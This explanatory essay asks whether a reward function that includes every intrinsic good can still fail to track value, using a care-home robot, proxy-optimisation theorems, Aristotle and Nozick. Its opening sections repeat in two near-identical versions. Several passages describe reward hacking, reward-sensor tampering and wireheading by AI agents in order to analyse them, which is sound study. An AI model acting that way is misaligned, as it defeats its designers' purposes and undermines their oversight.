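# Whether a reward function that excludes no good can still fail to track what is valuable

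## What a reward function is and what the question asks

A reward function is a rule that assigns a number to each outcome an artificial agent might bring about, or to each step towards it. Designers train or build the agent to make that number large. Reward functions are part of reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning in which a system learns by acting, receiving a score and adjusting its behaviour. Researchers have used this method to build systems that play the board game Go at a superhuman level, and to train language models.

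The simplest way for a reward function to go wrong is to leave out something valuable. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah et al., 2016) describes a robot that receives reward only for moving a box across a room. If a vase of water stands in its path, the robot will probably knock it over, because breaking the vase doesn't reduce its reward. The designer can add a penalty for breaking vases, but the robot could also short out electrical sockets or damage walls, and the list of things worth protecting has no obvious end. Even if a designer somehow finished the list, so that the reward function left out nothing of value, it is not clear that its numbers would be a good guide to how well things are going.

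### How an agent learns from reward

In *Reinforcement learning*, a guide for philosophers of mind, Haas starts with an agent, which selects actions, and an environment, which is everything the agent cannot change at will. This often includes even parts of the agent's own body. At each time step, the agent receives some information about the state of the environment and takes an action. The environment then enters a new state, and the agent receives a single number, the reward. The agent's policy is its rule for choosing actions in each situation, and learning means changing the policy to increase the total reward over time.

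The total usually gives less weight to rewards that come late. If r₁, r₂, r₃ and so on are the rewards at successive steps, the agent maximises the expected value of

r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …

where γ, the discount rate, lies between 0 and 1. With γ at 0.9, a reward of 10 at the third step adds 8.1 to the total. An agent that maximises a sum like this will take a step that pays nothing if the step leads to one that pays well. Haas's example is coffee. Drinking the coffee may be rewarding in itself, and grinding the beans almost certainly is not, but grinding has a high expected value because nobody gets to the drinking without it.

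The agent has to estimate these expected values from experience, and many algorithms can do this. One is temporal-difference learning, which corrects each prediction against the next one instead of waiting for the outcome. Haas explains it with a weather forecast. If a forecaster says on Monday that the chance of rain on Saturday is 90%, and on Tuesday that it is 60%, the method lowers Monday's estimate straight away.

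Other algorithms adjust the policy directly. Africa and Ting (2025), in *Does Self-Evaluation Enable Wireheading in Language Models?*, trained two fairly small language models this way in runs of 500 rounds. In each round the model wrote an answer and received a numerical reward. The training program subtracted a running average of earlier rewards from this reward. If the result was positive, the program changed the model's parameters to make the answer more likely, and if it was negative, less likely. The answer's quality affected training only through the reward, so if the reward was a poor guide to quality, nothing else in the procedure could correct for that.

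In reinforcement learning, the "value" of a state is the total reward an agent can expect from that state onwards. A state can have a high value in this sense even if nothing good will come of it. In this report, true value (V) is how good an outcome is, as determined by the things in it that are valuable for their own sake.

### The rule, the signal and the purpose

People use the word "reward" for at least three different things, and much of what follows depends on keeping them apart.

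*Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt, Hutter and colleagues, 2021) illustrates all three with a small example. An agent moves around a grid pushing rocks and diamonds. Its reward at each step is the number of diamonds in a goal area minus the number of rocks there. That subtraction is the reward function, a mathematical rule that takes a state of the grid and returns a number. Because the rule is abstract, no agent can damage it.

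But a machine has to carry out the rule. It must locate the diamonds and rocks, do the subtraction, and send the result to the agent. The number the agent receives is the reward signal. Amodei and colleagues note that even an abstract score "must be computed somewhere, such as a sensor or a set of transistors". An agent with enough freedom of action could in principle interfere with the sensor or the transistors, and then the signal would no longer match the rule.

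The designer's purpose is different again. Presumably the designer wanted diamonds collected and wrote the rule hoping that an agent maximising it would collect them. Haas describes reward in machine learning as the researcher's means of communicating what the agent should achieve. The message can misstate what the researcher had in mind, and it can also be corrupted before it reaches the agent.

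Technical papers make the same distinctions in different terms. Everitt and colleagues separate intended rewards, which encourage the task the designer had in mind, from observed rewards, which the agent receives, and place an implemented reward function between them. Africa and Ting write the intended reward as a function of the true state of the world and the implemented reward as a function of observations alone. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) represents the designer's preferences as one function and has the agent optimise another, which only approximates the first because the preferences are too complex to specify exactly. A proxy is a measurable quantity that designers reward in place of the thing that matters.

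A mismatch can arise between the designer's purpose and the reward rule, or between the rule and the signal the agent receives. Amodei and colleagues imagine a cleaning robot that earns reward for not seeing any messes and so shuts its eyes. The signal follows the rule exactly, but the rule doesn't match the purpose. They also imagine an agent that plays a board game and tampers with the sensor counting its score. In that case the rule may be exactly what the designer wanted, but the signal no longer follows it. Africa and Ting argue that a wrong rule calls for better specification of the reward, while a signal open to interference calls for an architecture that keeps the agent away from its own reward signal.

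The same behaviour can count as either fault, depending on where one takes the rule to end and the machinery to begin. If the cleaning robot's rule had been "no messes in the office", with a camera supplying the information, then shutting its eyes would have corrupted the input to a sensible rule.

The designer's purpose can also differ from true value. A designer can want something trivial or bad, and a reward function that served that purpose faithfully would not track what is valuable. Most work in machine learning sets this aside. Everitt and colleagues agree that generally capable systems should ultimately answer to moral principles, but they study a single intended task for simplicity. Their choice is reasonable, but it means that an experiment in which reward departs from the designer's purpose is evidence about value only if we assume the purpose was good.

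### What is good for its own sake

Judging how good an outcome is requires some view of what makes outcomes good. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intrinsic vs. Extrinsic Value* (2002) introduces the standard distinction by asking why it is good to help people in need. Perhaps it is good because their needs are met, and perhaps that is good because it brings them pleasure. Repeating the question eventually leads to something whose goodness does not come from anything else. This is an intrinsic good, valuable for its own sake. An instrumental good is valuable only because it leads to something else that is valuable. Medicine and money are plausible examples.

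Philosophers disagree about which things have intrinsic value. Hedonists hold that pleasure is the only intrinsic good and pain the only intrinsic evil. Epicurus, Jeremy Bentham, John Stuart Mill and Henry Sidgwick all held some version of this view. In 1973, the philosopher William Frankena drew up one of the longest lists of intrinsic goods. It includes life and consciousness, health, pleasure and happiness, knowledge, beauty, moral virtue, love and friendship, a just distribution of goods, achievement, freedom, peace, adventure and a good reputation, among other things. The encyclopedia notes that the list conspicuously omits wildernesses and animal species, which many people now think have intrinsic value.

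G. E. Moore proposed settling such disputes by imagining a thing existing by itself and asking whether its existence would be good. He thought this test counted against hedonism, because a hedonist has to prefer a world of pleasure alone to a world with slightly less pleasure that also contains knowledge, love and the enjoyment of beauty. Moore found that preference absurd. Some philosophers still defend hedonism, and the question remains open.

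We can ask the question about reward functions without first settling which things are good. If the hedonist is right, we can ask whether a reward function that takes pleasure and pain into account gives higher numbers when there is more pleasure and less pain. If Frankena is right, we can ask the same about each entry on his list. A longer list makes it harder to include every good, but we still have to ask whether including every good is enough to track what is valuable.

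Instrumental goods create another difficulty for reward design. Designers may want to reward an agent for useful steps towards a goal, since the agent may rarely reach the goal itself. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) repeats an old warning that an agent rewarded for subgoals may find a way to achieve them without achieving the real goal. For example, if Haas's coffee-maker were rewarded for grinding beans, it might keep grinding them and never make coffee. The paper adds that designers can create this problem unintentionally. When a system learns its reward function from human feedback, and the people giving feedback respond to how promising an action looks, the learned function can reward the means instead of the ends.

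A single number may also be unable to represent everything good. The computer scientist Richard Sutton proposed the reward hypothesis, which holds that everything we mean by goals and purposes amounts to maximising the expected total of one received number. *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), a survey of the field, says that whether this is true depends on what one means by "goals and purposes". *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (2022) works out the conditions that goals must meet for the hypothesis to hold, without affirming or refuting it. *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning* (2024) raises one kind of exception. A reward function cannot express that two outcomes are incomparable (neither is better, and they are not equally good) or that two goods share no common scale, because any two numbers are either equal or one is larger.

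Someone who thinks that health and friendship have no common scale will take this seriously, and may well be right to. But it would make the question about reward functions too easy, because if a number can't represent true value, no reward function can match it. The harder case, and I think the more interesting one for a designer, is where V is a number and a reward function that leaves out no good could have matched it but doesn't.

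## What a reward function is and what the question asks

A reward function is a rule that assigns a number to each outcome an artificial agent might bring about, or to each step on the way to it. Designers train or build the agent to make that number large. Reward functions are part of reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning in which a system improves by acting, receiving a score and adjusting how it acts. Researchers have used this method to train language models and programs that play the board game Go at a superhuman level.

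The simplest way a reward function can go wrong is by leaving out something valuable. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016) describes a robot that is rewarded only for moving a box across a room. If a vase of water is in its path, the robot will probably knock it over, because breaking the vase doesn't reduce its reward. The designer can add a penalty for breaking vases, but the robot could also short out electrical sockets or damage walls, and the list of things worth protecting has no obvious end. Suppose a designer somehow finished the list, so that the reward function left out nothing of value. It would still be unclear whether the rewards it assigned were a good guide to how well things were going.

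### How an agent learns from reward

*Reinforcement learning*, Haas's guide for philosophers of mind, starts from an agent, which selects actions, and an environment, which is everything outside the agent that it cannot change at will. The environment often includes parts of the agent's own body. At each time step, the agent receives some information about the state of the environment and takes an action. The environment then enters a new state, and the agent receives a single number, the reward. The agent's policy is its rule for choosing actions in each situation, and learning means changing the policy so that the total reward over time goes up.

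The total usually gives less weight to rewards that come late. If r₁, r₂, r₃ and so on are the rewards at successive steps, the agent maximises the expected value of

r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …

where γ, the discount rate, lies between 0 and 1. With γ at 0.9, a reward of 10 at the third step adds 8.1 to the total. An agent that maximises a sum like this will take a step that pays nothing if the step leads to one that pays well. Haas gives the example of coffee. Drinking the coffee may be rewarding in itself, and grinding the beans almost certainly is not, but grinding has a high expected value because it is a necessary step towards the drinking.

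The agent has to estimate these expected values from experience, and many algorithms do this. Temporal-difference learning, for example, adjusts each prediction toward the next one instead of waiting for the outcome. If a forecaster puts the chance of rain on Saturday at 90% on Monday, then at 60% on Tuesday, the method lowers Monday's estimate straight away.

Other algorithms adjust the policy directly. Africa and Ting (2025), in *Does Self-Evaluation Enable Wireheading in Language Models?*, trained two fairly small language models this way for 500 rounds at a time. In each round the model wrote an answer and received a numerical reward. The training program subtracted a running average of earlier rewards from it, then changed the model's parameters to make the answer more likely if the result was positive and less likely if it was negative. The answer's quality affected this procedure only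 through the reward, so if the reward was a poor guide to quality, nothing else in the procedure could correct for it.

In reinforcement learning, the "value" of a state is the total reward an agent can expect from that state onwards. A state that leads to high reward has a high value in this sense even if nothing good will come of it. True value, or V for short, is instead how good an outcome is, as determined by the things in it that are valuable for their own sake.

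### The rule, the signal and the purpose

People use the word "reward" for at least three different things. *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt, Hutter and colleagues, 2021) contains a small example that includes all three. An agent moves around a grid pushing rocks and diamonds. Its reward at each step is the number of diamonds in a goal area minus the number of rocks there. That subtraction is the reward function, a mathematical rule that assigns a number to each state of the grid and that no agent can change.

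A machine, however, has to carry out the rule. It must detect where the diamonds and rocks are, do the subtraction, and send the result to the agent. The number the agent receives is the reward signal. Amodei and colleagues point out that even an abstract score "must be computed somewhere, such as a sensor or a set of transistors". An agent with enough freedom of action could in principle interfere with the sensor or the transistors, and the signal would then no longer be what the rule prescribes.

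The designer's purpose is different again. Presumably the designer wanted diamonds collected, and wrote the rule hoping that an agent maximising reward would collect them. Haas describes reward in machine learning as the researcher's means of communicating what the agent should achieve. The reward can misstate what the researcher wants, and it can also be corrupted before it reaches the agent.

Technical papers make similar distinctions. Everitt and colleagues separate intended rewards, which encourage the task the designer had in mind, from observed rewards, which the agent receives. Africa and Ting write the intended reward as a function of the true state of the world and the implemented reward as a function of observations alone. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) represents the designer's preferences by one function and has the agent optimise another that only approximates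 it, because the preferences are too complex to specify exactly. A proxy is a measurable quantity that designers reward in place of what matters.

A reward rule may not match the designer's purpose, and the reward signal may not match the rule. Amodei and colleagues imagine a cleaning robot that earns reward for not seeing any messes and so shuts its eyes. The signal matches the rule perfectly, but the rule doesn't match the purpose. They also imagine an agent playing a board game that tampers with the sensor counting its score. In that case the rule may be exactly what the designer wanted, but the signal no longer matches it. Africa and Ting argue that these faults call for different repairs. A wrong rule calls for better specification of the reward, while a signal open to interference calls for an architecture that keeps the agent from controlling it.

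The same behaviour can count as either fault, depending on where one draws the line between the rule and the machinery that supplies its input. If the cleaning robot's rule had been "no messes in the office", with a camera supplying the information, shutting its eyes would have corrupted the input to a sensible rule.

The designer's purpose is also distinct from true value. A designer can want something trivial or bad, and a reward function can serve that purpose faithfully without tracking what is valuable. Everitt and colleagues agree that generally capable systems should ultimately answer to moral principles, but for simplicity they study a single intended task. That choice is reasonable, but it means that an experiment in which reward departs from the designer's purpose is evidence about value only if we also assume the purpose was good.

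### What is good for its own sake

Judging how good an outcome is requires a view of what makes outcomes good. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intrinsic vs. Extrinsic Value* (2002) introduces the standard distinction with a chain of questions. Why is it good to help people in need? Perhaps it is good that they get what they need. Why is that good? Perhaps it brings them pleasure. Eventually the questioner reaches something whose goodness does not come from anything else. This is an intrinsic good, which is valuable for its own sake. An instrumental good is valuable only because it leads to something else that is valuable. Medicine and money are plausible examples.

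Philosophers disagree about what is intrinsically good. Hedonists hold that pleasure is the only intrinsic good and pain the only intrinsic evil. Epicurus, Jeremy Bentham, John Stuart Mill and Henry Sidgwick all held some version of this view. In 1973, William Frankena published one of the longest lists of intrinsic goods, which includes life and consciousness, health, pleasure and happiness, knowledge, beauty, moral virtue, love and friendship, a just distribution of goods, achievement, freedom, peace, adventure and a good reputation. Yet the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that the list conspicuously omits wildernesses and animal species, which a growing number of people think have intrinsic value.

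G. E. Moore proposed approaching such disputes by imagining a thing existing entirely by itself and asking whether its existence would be good. He thought hedonism incredible because a hedonist has to prefer a world of pleasure alone to a world with slightly less pleasure that also contains knowledge, love and the enjoyment of beauty. Hedonists can accept that result, and the dispute remains open.

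We can ask the question about reward functions without first settling what is good. If the hedonist is right, we can ask whether a reward function that takes pleasure and pain into account gives higher numbers when there is more pleasure and less pain. We can ask the same about each entry on Frankena's list if he is right. A longer list makes it harder to include every good, but whether including every good is enough is a separate question.

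Designers may reward an agent for instrumental goods, such as useful steps towards a goal, because the agent may rarely reach the goal itself. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) repeats an old warning that an agent rewarded for subgoals may find a way to achieve them without achieving the real goal. For example, a coffee-making robot rewarded for grinding beans might keep grinding them and never make coffee. Designers can also reward the means unintentionally. When a system learns its reward function from human feedback, and people do not give feedback in the way the designers assumed, the learned function can reward the means to the goal instead of the goal itself.

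A single number may also be unable to represent everything good. The computer scientist Richard Sutton proposed the reward hypothesis, which says that everything we mean by goals and purposes amounts to maximising the expected total of a single received number. *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), an overview of the field, notes that whether this is true depends on what one means by "goals and purposes". *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (2022) works out the conditions that goals must meet for the hypothesis to hold. *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning* (2024) focuses on the exceptions. Two outcomes may be incomparable, meaning that neither is better and they are not equally good, or two goods may share no common scale. A single reward number cannot express either fact, since any two numbers are equal or one is larger.

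Someone who thinks that health and friendship have no common scale will take seriously the possibility that a number cannot represent true value, and may well be right to. But that would make the question about reward functions too easy, because no reward function could then match true value. In the harder case, V is a number that a reward function could match, but a reward function that leaves out no good still fails to match it.

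### The care home, and the claim

A robot in a care home has ten hours to divide between looking after the residents' health and giving them company. For their health, it might bring medicines and help people exercise. For company, it might talk with residents or take them to see one another. Both uses of its time do some good. Nobody can directly measure how healthy or lonely the residents are, so monitors report on both, and the robot receives a number based on those reports.

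The reward function here is the rule that turns the state of the home into a number, and the signal is the number that reaches the robot's software. Suppose the purpose is for the residents to be well and not be alone. Frankena's list includes health by name and company under friendship and affection. The example also works if, as a hedonist would say, both are instrumental and what matters is how much the residents enjoy their lives, though the monitors should then report on that enjoyment.

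This robot's reward function appears to exclude no good. But if the company monitor mistakes television voices for conversation, the robot can collect reward for company by leaving the television on, even though the residents are still alone.

The claim to be tested is that a reward function can give a number to every outcome and list every intrinsic good, yet its numbers can fail to track whether those goods exist. Tracking means roughly that the reward changes as the intrinsic goods change and does not change for other reasons. "Excluding no good" can be read in four ways, and the claim has to be tested under each.

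### Hacking, tampering and wireheading

Three terms describe what an agent may do when its reward and the designer's purpose can come apart. As working definitions:

- Reward hacking is getting high reward in a way that defeats the designer's purpose, by whatever route.
- Reward tampering is reward hacking that works by altering the process that computes or delivers the reward.
- Wireheading is raising the reward signal directly instead of producing what the designer meant it to indicate.

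Reward hacking is the broadest of these terms. *AI Finds A Way* (2026) divides it into cases where the reward itself is flawed and cases where the reward is reasonable but glitches or omissions in the environment let the agent bypass the challenge. It acknowledges that the boundary is fuzzy. Authors also distinguish wireheading from reward tampering in different ways, and some use the words interchangeably.

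*Satisfied, Not Solving* (Metoyer, 2026) illustrates the contrast between reward hacking and wireheading. An agent in a simple computer world has artificial needs that build up over time, and it receives reward whenever a need falls. Picking up a key reduces one of these needs. An agent that repeatedly drops the key and picks it up again is hacking its reward, although the reward process is working as designed. Metoyer also gave some agents an action that resets the needs directly, and counts using it as wireheading because it changes the quantities from which the program calculates reward.

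All three terms describe an agent's conduct, whereas the claim about the care home concerns a function. A monitor that counts the television as conversation is faulty even if the robot never touches the television. A robot could also raise its signal by interfering with the monitors even if the rule, as written, matched true value exactly, so tampering does not by itself show that the rule was faulty.

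## What it means for a reward function to exclude no good

In the care home, let h be the hours the robot spends on the residents' health and c the hours it spends keeping them company. Both are at least zero, and their sum is at most ten. For now, we ignore the monitors and assume that the reward depends on the hours themselves and that more hours spent on either good produce more of it.

A designer who claims that this robot's reward function excludes no good could mean any of four things:

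- Every outcome gets a number. However the robot spends the day, the rule assigns a reward to it.
- Every good has a term. The written formula has a part for health and a part for company.
- The highest-reward outcomes rule out no good. For each good, at least one of the outcomes that earn the most reward contains it.
- The reward varies with each good. If the amount of health or company changes and the other stays the same, the number changes.

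A constant function shows how far apart these are. A rule that pays 7 whatever the robot does assigns a number to every outcome. It also rules out no good at the top, because all outcomes tie for the highest reward, including days with plenty of both health and company. But the formula has no term for either good, and the reward never varies. Other simple rules fail in other places:

| Reward | Number for every outcome | Term for every good | No good ruled out at the top | Varies with each good |
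|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7, whatever happens | yes | no | yes | no |
| √h | yes | no | no | no |
| √h, plus √c once h passes 12 | yes | yes | no | no |
| 2h + c | yes | yes | no | yes |
| log h + log c | no | yes | yes | yes, where it exists |
| the residents' enjoyment | yes | no | yes | yes |
| √h + √c | yes | yes | yes | yes |

The threshold rule includes a term for company, but the term never affects the reward because it applies only after twelve hours of health care and the day has ten. The rule 2h + c rewards every hour of company, but it rewards health care twice as much, so the robot receives the highest reward (20) by providing no company. The logarithmic rule is undefined for a day without company, because zero has no logarithm, although its reward is highest for an even split.

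The row for enjoyment depends on facts about the residents. Suppose their enjoyment rises with health and company exactly as √h + √c does, and the designer rewards enjoyment alone. If Frankena was right that health and friendship are goods in their own right, the reward formula has no term for two goods, yet the reward varies with both.

Whether a good has a term depends on how someone wrote the formula, while the other three properties depend only on the function's outputs. So a list of terms is weak assurance that a reward function leaves nothing out, even though it is probably what most people have in mind when they say so. Variation comes closest to tracking, but a reward can vary with a good in the wrong direction, for example by falling with every hour of company.

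### Why omission looked like the main danger

In *Of myths and moonshine* (2014), the computer scientist Stuart Russell argued that when a system optimises a function of n variables but its objective depends on only k of them, where k is smaller than n, it "will often set the remaining unconstrained variables to extreme values". If people care about one of the omitted variables, the solution may be highly undesirable. Russell compared this to King Midas, who wished that everything he touched would turn to gold and then could not eat.

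A system can lower a variable that its reward function omits even if it isn't directly rewarded for doing so. Lowering the variable doesn't reduce the reward, so even the slightest gain in reward elsewhere is reason enough to lower it.

In the care home, let true value be

V = √h + √c

The square roots give each good diminishing returns, so the first hour of company adds 1 to V and the fifth adds about 0.24. Suppose the designer forgets company and sets R = √h. The robot gives all ten hours to health, and V is √10, or 3.16. With an even split, V would be 2√5, or 4.47. Moving a single hour from health to company would raise V from 3.16 to 4.00, but the robot doesn't move it because that would lower the reward from 3.16 to 3.00.

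Adding √c to the reward repairs the fault completely. R is then the same function as V, and the robot splits the day evenly. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021) write in *Consequences of Misaligned AI* that the usual assumption that better optimisation produces more value is "surely justified" if the objective completely represents the designer's goals. That is true, but a reward function can include every good without completely representing those goals. For example, the reward 2h + c includes both goods, but a robot that maximises it leaves the residents alone all day.

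Finishing the list may also be impossible. In *The Evolutionary Origin of Values*, Heylighen (2026) notes that someone buying an ordinary product may care about price, safety, beauty, reliability, sustainability, the effort of getting it home and whether the seller deserves support, and further reflection keeps adding to the list. People are unaware of many of the values they act on, so they cannot write them down. Heylighen adds that even someone who stopped at 24 criteria would have to score each option on every one and decide how much each should count. He concludes that programs may come to make better decisions than people, but only if people give up trying to program the values in explicitly.

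Russell's "often" needs some defence. *Dangerous optimisation includes variance minimisation*, a post on the Alignment Forum, questions whether the claim is obvious. A system is likely to push other variables to extremes if it has to maximise the rewarded ones, but it may only have to bring the rewarded ones to ordinary values. A robot that had to provide just four hours of health care would have six hours left over, and its reward would give it no reason to provide or withhold company.

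### When a missing good is costly

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell turned Russell's argument into a theorem. In their model, the state of the world is a list of L numbers, one for each attribute a human cares about. The human's utility U and a cost function C both rise with every attribute. Resources are limited, so a state is feasible only if C is zero or less. Each attribute also has a lower bound. The human gives the robot a proxy that depends on fewer than L attributes and rises with each of those. The robot then changes the world, by any route through feasible states, until the proxy is as high as it can go. The care home is an example with two attributes, a proxy that depends on one of them, and C = h + c − 10.

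Their first result is that if the world settles into a final state, every attribute the proxy doesn't mention ends at its lower bound. Suppose some company remained. The robot could cut company slightly and spend the freed time on health, which would raise the proxy, so the state could not have been final. The proof doesn't depend on how the robot searches. The authors call the result unsurprising and note that the final state may not even be suboptimal.

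The proof depends on the goods competing. Because C rises with every attribute, more company always leaves less room for health. Without that competition, an omitted good can still be provided if it contributes enough to a rewarded one. Suppose company made health care work better, so that the residents' health was √(h × (1 + c)). A robot rewarded only for health would then spend 4.5 hours on company.

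Uncertainty gives less protection against extreme values than *AGI is likely to be cautious* suggests. The paper argues that extreme values are likely only when the system knows its environment perfectly, which no real system does. The model does contain no uncertainty, but the philosopher Neth points out in *Against Proxy Optimization* that the results still hold if we read each attribute as an expected value. A robot that suspected that loneliness makes people ill would have a reason to provide company, but only for the sake of their health.

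Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's main theorem gives conditions under which optimising an incomplete proxy eventually takes utility to or below any level we pick, however low. For every level of utility u, the set of states that satisfy the cost constraint and have utility of at least u must be compact. Roughly, this means that pushing the world too far in any direction either breaks the cost constraint or brings utility below u. At least one attribute that the proxy omits must also be able to fall far enough. The compactness condition is necessary. If it fails for some u, the robot can maximise some incomplete proxy while utility keeps returning to u or above.

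The condition usually holds because of diminishing returns. The paper defines the sensitivity of an attribute as the utility gained from a little more of it, divided by the resources the increase uses. If sensitivity never rises as an attribute grows, and tends to zero, then (with some technical assumptions) the sets are compact. Each further gain in a rewarded attribute is worth less, and the robot achieves it by reducing other attributes, which may become more valuable as they run down.

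They illustrate this with a system that recommends content. The designer cares about advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being. Utility is the sum of the four, and their squares can add up to at most 100. Well-being is extremely hard to measure, so the designer rewards only revenue and engagement quality. Utility rose, levelled off and then fell quickly, and rewarding any other pair of attributes also ended in a loss. The best possible total is 20, with each attribute at 5. If no attribute can go below zero, a system that maximises the sum of two attributes ends with about 7.1 on each and a total of 14.1.

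Neth has two objections to the main theorem. First, the theorem shows that omission would be disastrous if the lower bounds were low enough, but they might not be. He imagines a world whose value is happiness plus beauty, where a robot maximises happiness alone and ends with a total of about 4.25. That is a loss if the world began with 3 of each, but a small gain if it began with 2 of each. Second, the compactness condition excludes every utility function with a floor, although omission can clearly do harm even when there is a limit to how bad things can get. The care home illustrates both points. Neither hours nor V can go below zero, so forgetting company lowers V by only 1.31.

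He proposes a different condition, Actual Balance, which holds when some good the reward function doesn't mention is above its minimum today, and every feasible state with that good at its minimum is worse than today. Optimising the proxy must then eventually leave things worse than they were. In the care home, a day without company is worth at most 3.16. If the residents now get four hours of health care and four of company, V is 4.00, so the robot will make things worse. If they now get two hours of each, V is 2.83, and optimising even a reward function that omits company is an improvement.

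I find this condition more useful because a designer could have some idea of whether it holds. It still concerns only where optimisation ends, not when the loss occurs.

### Two remedies

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's first remedy is to stop the robot from affecting anything its reward function leaves out. If those attributes don't change, and the proxy scores the others as the human would, every gain in the proxy is a gain in utility. Suppose the residents start with four hours of health care and one of company, so that V is 3.00. A robot that must leave company alone can raise health care to nine hours, which brings V to 4.00. Without the restriction, V would have ended at 3.16. But 4.00 is still below 4.47, and Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell acknowledge that it is hard to make a robot avoid affecting a large and unknown set of attributes.

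The other remedy is for the human to look at the world at regular intervals and either give the robot a new proxy or switch it off. This guarantees nothing if the robot can destroy large amounts of an unmentioned good for a tiny gain in a rewarded one. The guarantee therefore requires an efficient robot, which gives up one good only to get more of another. If the human then rewards the attributes with the highest sensitivity at the time, utility is sure to rise as long as the changes are small enough.

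With nine hours of health care and one of company, a little more company is worth three times as much as a little more health care, so the designer should reward company. V rises until the robot reaches five hours of each. The designer has to step in at that point, because a robot still rewarded for company would continue to ten hours of company. The method works only if the robot changes the world slowly enough for people to react and doesn't hinder them when they do. The process is guaranteed to converge on the best feasible state if the designer combines the two remedies and rewards the most and least sensitive attributes while holding the rest fixed.

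Neth doubts that designers could follow this advice. Different attributes need rewarding at different times, so designers must be able to measure all of them and know how much each contributes to true utility. But designers use a proxy because these things are hard to measure. Neth suggests that they instead stop when things start getting worse and then look for a better proxy. This is less demanding because they need to know only whether true utility is going up or down, though that can be hard to tell when the effects are delayed.

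Russell (2022) argues in *If We Succeed* that outside artificial settings, people have very little chance of specifying their objectives "completely and correctly". He therefore proposes machines that start out uncertain about what people want and learn it from what people do. Such a machine will generally avoid changing things whose value it hasn't learned. This resembles the first remedy, but nobody has to name the things in advance. However, the machine has to learn from imperfect evidence. In Russell's example, a chess player loses through a mistake, and a machine that assumed the player was perfectly rational might conclude that the player wanted to lose.

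### Aristotle's complete end

In the *Nicomachean Ethics*, Aristotle looks for the highest good, one that would leave nothing out. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Aristotle's Ethics* lists three characteristics of this good: it is desirable for itself, it is not desirable for the sake of any other good, and all other goods are desirable for its sake. Aristotle calls it *eudaimonia*, usually translated as "happiness". He requires it to be complete, meaning that people always choose it for itself and never for something further, and self-sufficient, meaning that by itself it makes a life desirable and lacking in nothing.

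Aristotle adds that happiness is the most desirable of all things without counting as one good among others. If it were, adding even the least of goods would make it more desirable. We can therefore test whether an account of happiness omits a good by asking whether adding that good would improve the life it describes. A life of perfect health without company fails this test, because company would improve it.

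Ackrill (1980), in *Aristotle on Eudaimonia*, takes completeness to mean inclusion. On his reading, nobody seeks the most final end for the sake of anything else, "because it includes all final ends". This explains how something can be good in itself and also for the sake of happiness. An hour of conversation with a friend is worth having for its own sake and is also part of a happy life.

On the rival reading, happiness is one dominant good, theoretical contemplation, which Aristotle ranks highest in Book X. *The Final Good in Aristotle's Ethics* grants that he sometimes seems to be "fumbling for the idea of an inclusive end", and that his remark about adding goods should have led him to it. Some scholars think this ambiguity is present throughout the *Ethics*.

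A reward function would need a term for every intrinsic good on the inclusive reading, but only a single term on the dominant one. An agent that maximised that single term would protect friendship only as far as friendship helped contemplation, much as the robot provided 4.5 hours of company for the sake of health. If friendship is also good in itself, the agent may protect it too little.

Richardson (1992) describes a position in between, in which virtue, honour, pleasure and contemplation are all final ends, but people also seek the first three for the sake of contemplation, and all four for the sake of happiness. A list of the four would leave out that they must support one another, and that this regulates how much of each a person should pursue and in what way.

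Even on the inclusive reading, Aristotle's test identifies only a life that lacks nothing, but a reward function also has to rank lives that lack something. A day with six hours of health care and two of company falls short of the best day, as does a day with three hours of health care and four of company, so both fail the test. The first scores slightly higher under V, at 3.86 to 3.73, but a designer could not have worked out that ranking from the list of goods alone.

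## What it means for a reward to track what is valuable

To score one imperfect day at 3.86 and another at 3.73, a reward has to depend on the goods in the right way. That dependence is what "tracking" means, and it has two halves:

- Sensitivity. If an intrinsic good changes and all else stays fixed, the reward changes accordingly.
- No irrelevant dependence. If no intrinsic good changes, the reward doesn't change either.

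Here, "accordingly" means that when a change in one good changes V, the reward changes in proportion. If the reward only had to rise whenever a change in one good raised V, 2h + c would pass, even though it leads the robot to provide no company. The proportionality requirement excludes 2h + c because that reward rises as much for the fifth hour of company as for the first, although the first adds more to V. In the care home, a reward that passes both halves must be V multiplied by a positive constant, with perhaps another constant added.

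A reward can put outcomes in the same order as V and still lead the robot to choose worse actions when outcomes are uncertain, because reinforcement learning maximises expected reward. V² orders outcomes as V does, so a robot that knew exactly what each action would lead to would behave identically under both. But suppose the robot can choose either a day worth 3 for certain or a gamble with even chances of the best day (4.47) and a day with no care of any kind (0). The gamble has an expected V of 2.24, so the robot should take the certain day. The expected V² is 10 for the gamble and 9 for the certain day, so a robot rewarded with V² gambles.

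*Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) uses the weaker standard, under which a proxy is misspecified if it fails to preserve the true objective's order. The paper also defines a "proxy gap" as the true reward minus the proxy. The size of that gap is a poor test of tracking, since the proxies V + 5 and 2V both differ from the true reward V but track it perfectly.

### Beliefs and actions that track

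The term "track" comes from the theory of knowledge. In *Knowledge and Scepticism* (Nozick, 1988), an abridged reprint from a 1981 book, Robert Nozick proposes that a true belief counts as knowledge if it meets two conditions. The person would not hold the belief if it were false, and would hold it if it were true.

Nozick illustrates the first condition with a driver who sees a real barn in a region full of papier-mâché copies. The driver correctly believes it is a barn, but if it were not a barn, it might well be a copy, and the driver would still believe it was a barn. So the driver doesn't know it is a barn. If the only copies are in another country, the driver can know it is a barn from the same glance.

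The second condition deals with a case in which psychologists keep a man floating in a tank and stimulate his brain to make him believe that he is in a tank. His belief is true, and he wouldn't have it if he weren't there. But the psychologists could have given him any belief, so he could easily have been in the tank without believing it. As Nozick writes, "Perfect sensitivity would involve beliefs and facts varying together."

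The care home's company monitor fails the first condition because it would register company whenever the television was on, even if the residents had none. A monitor that missed quiet conversations would fail the second condition.

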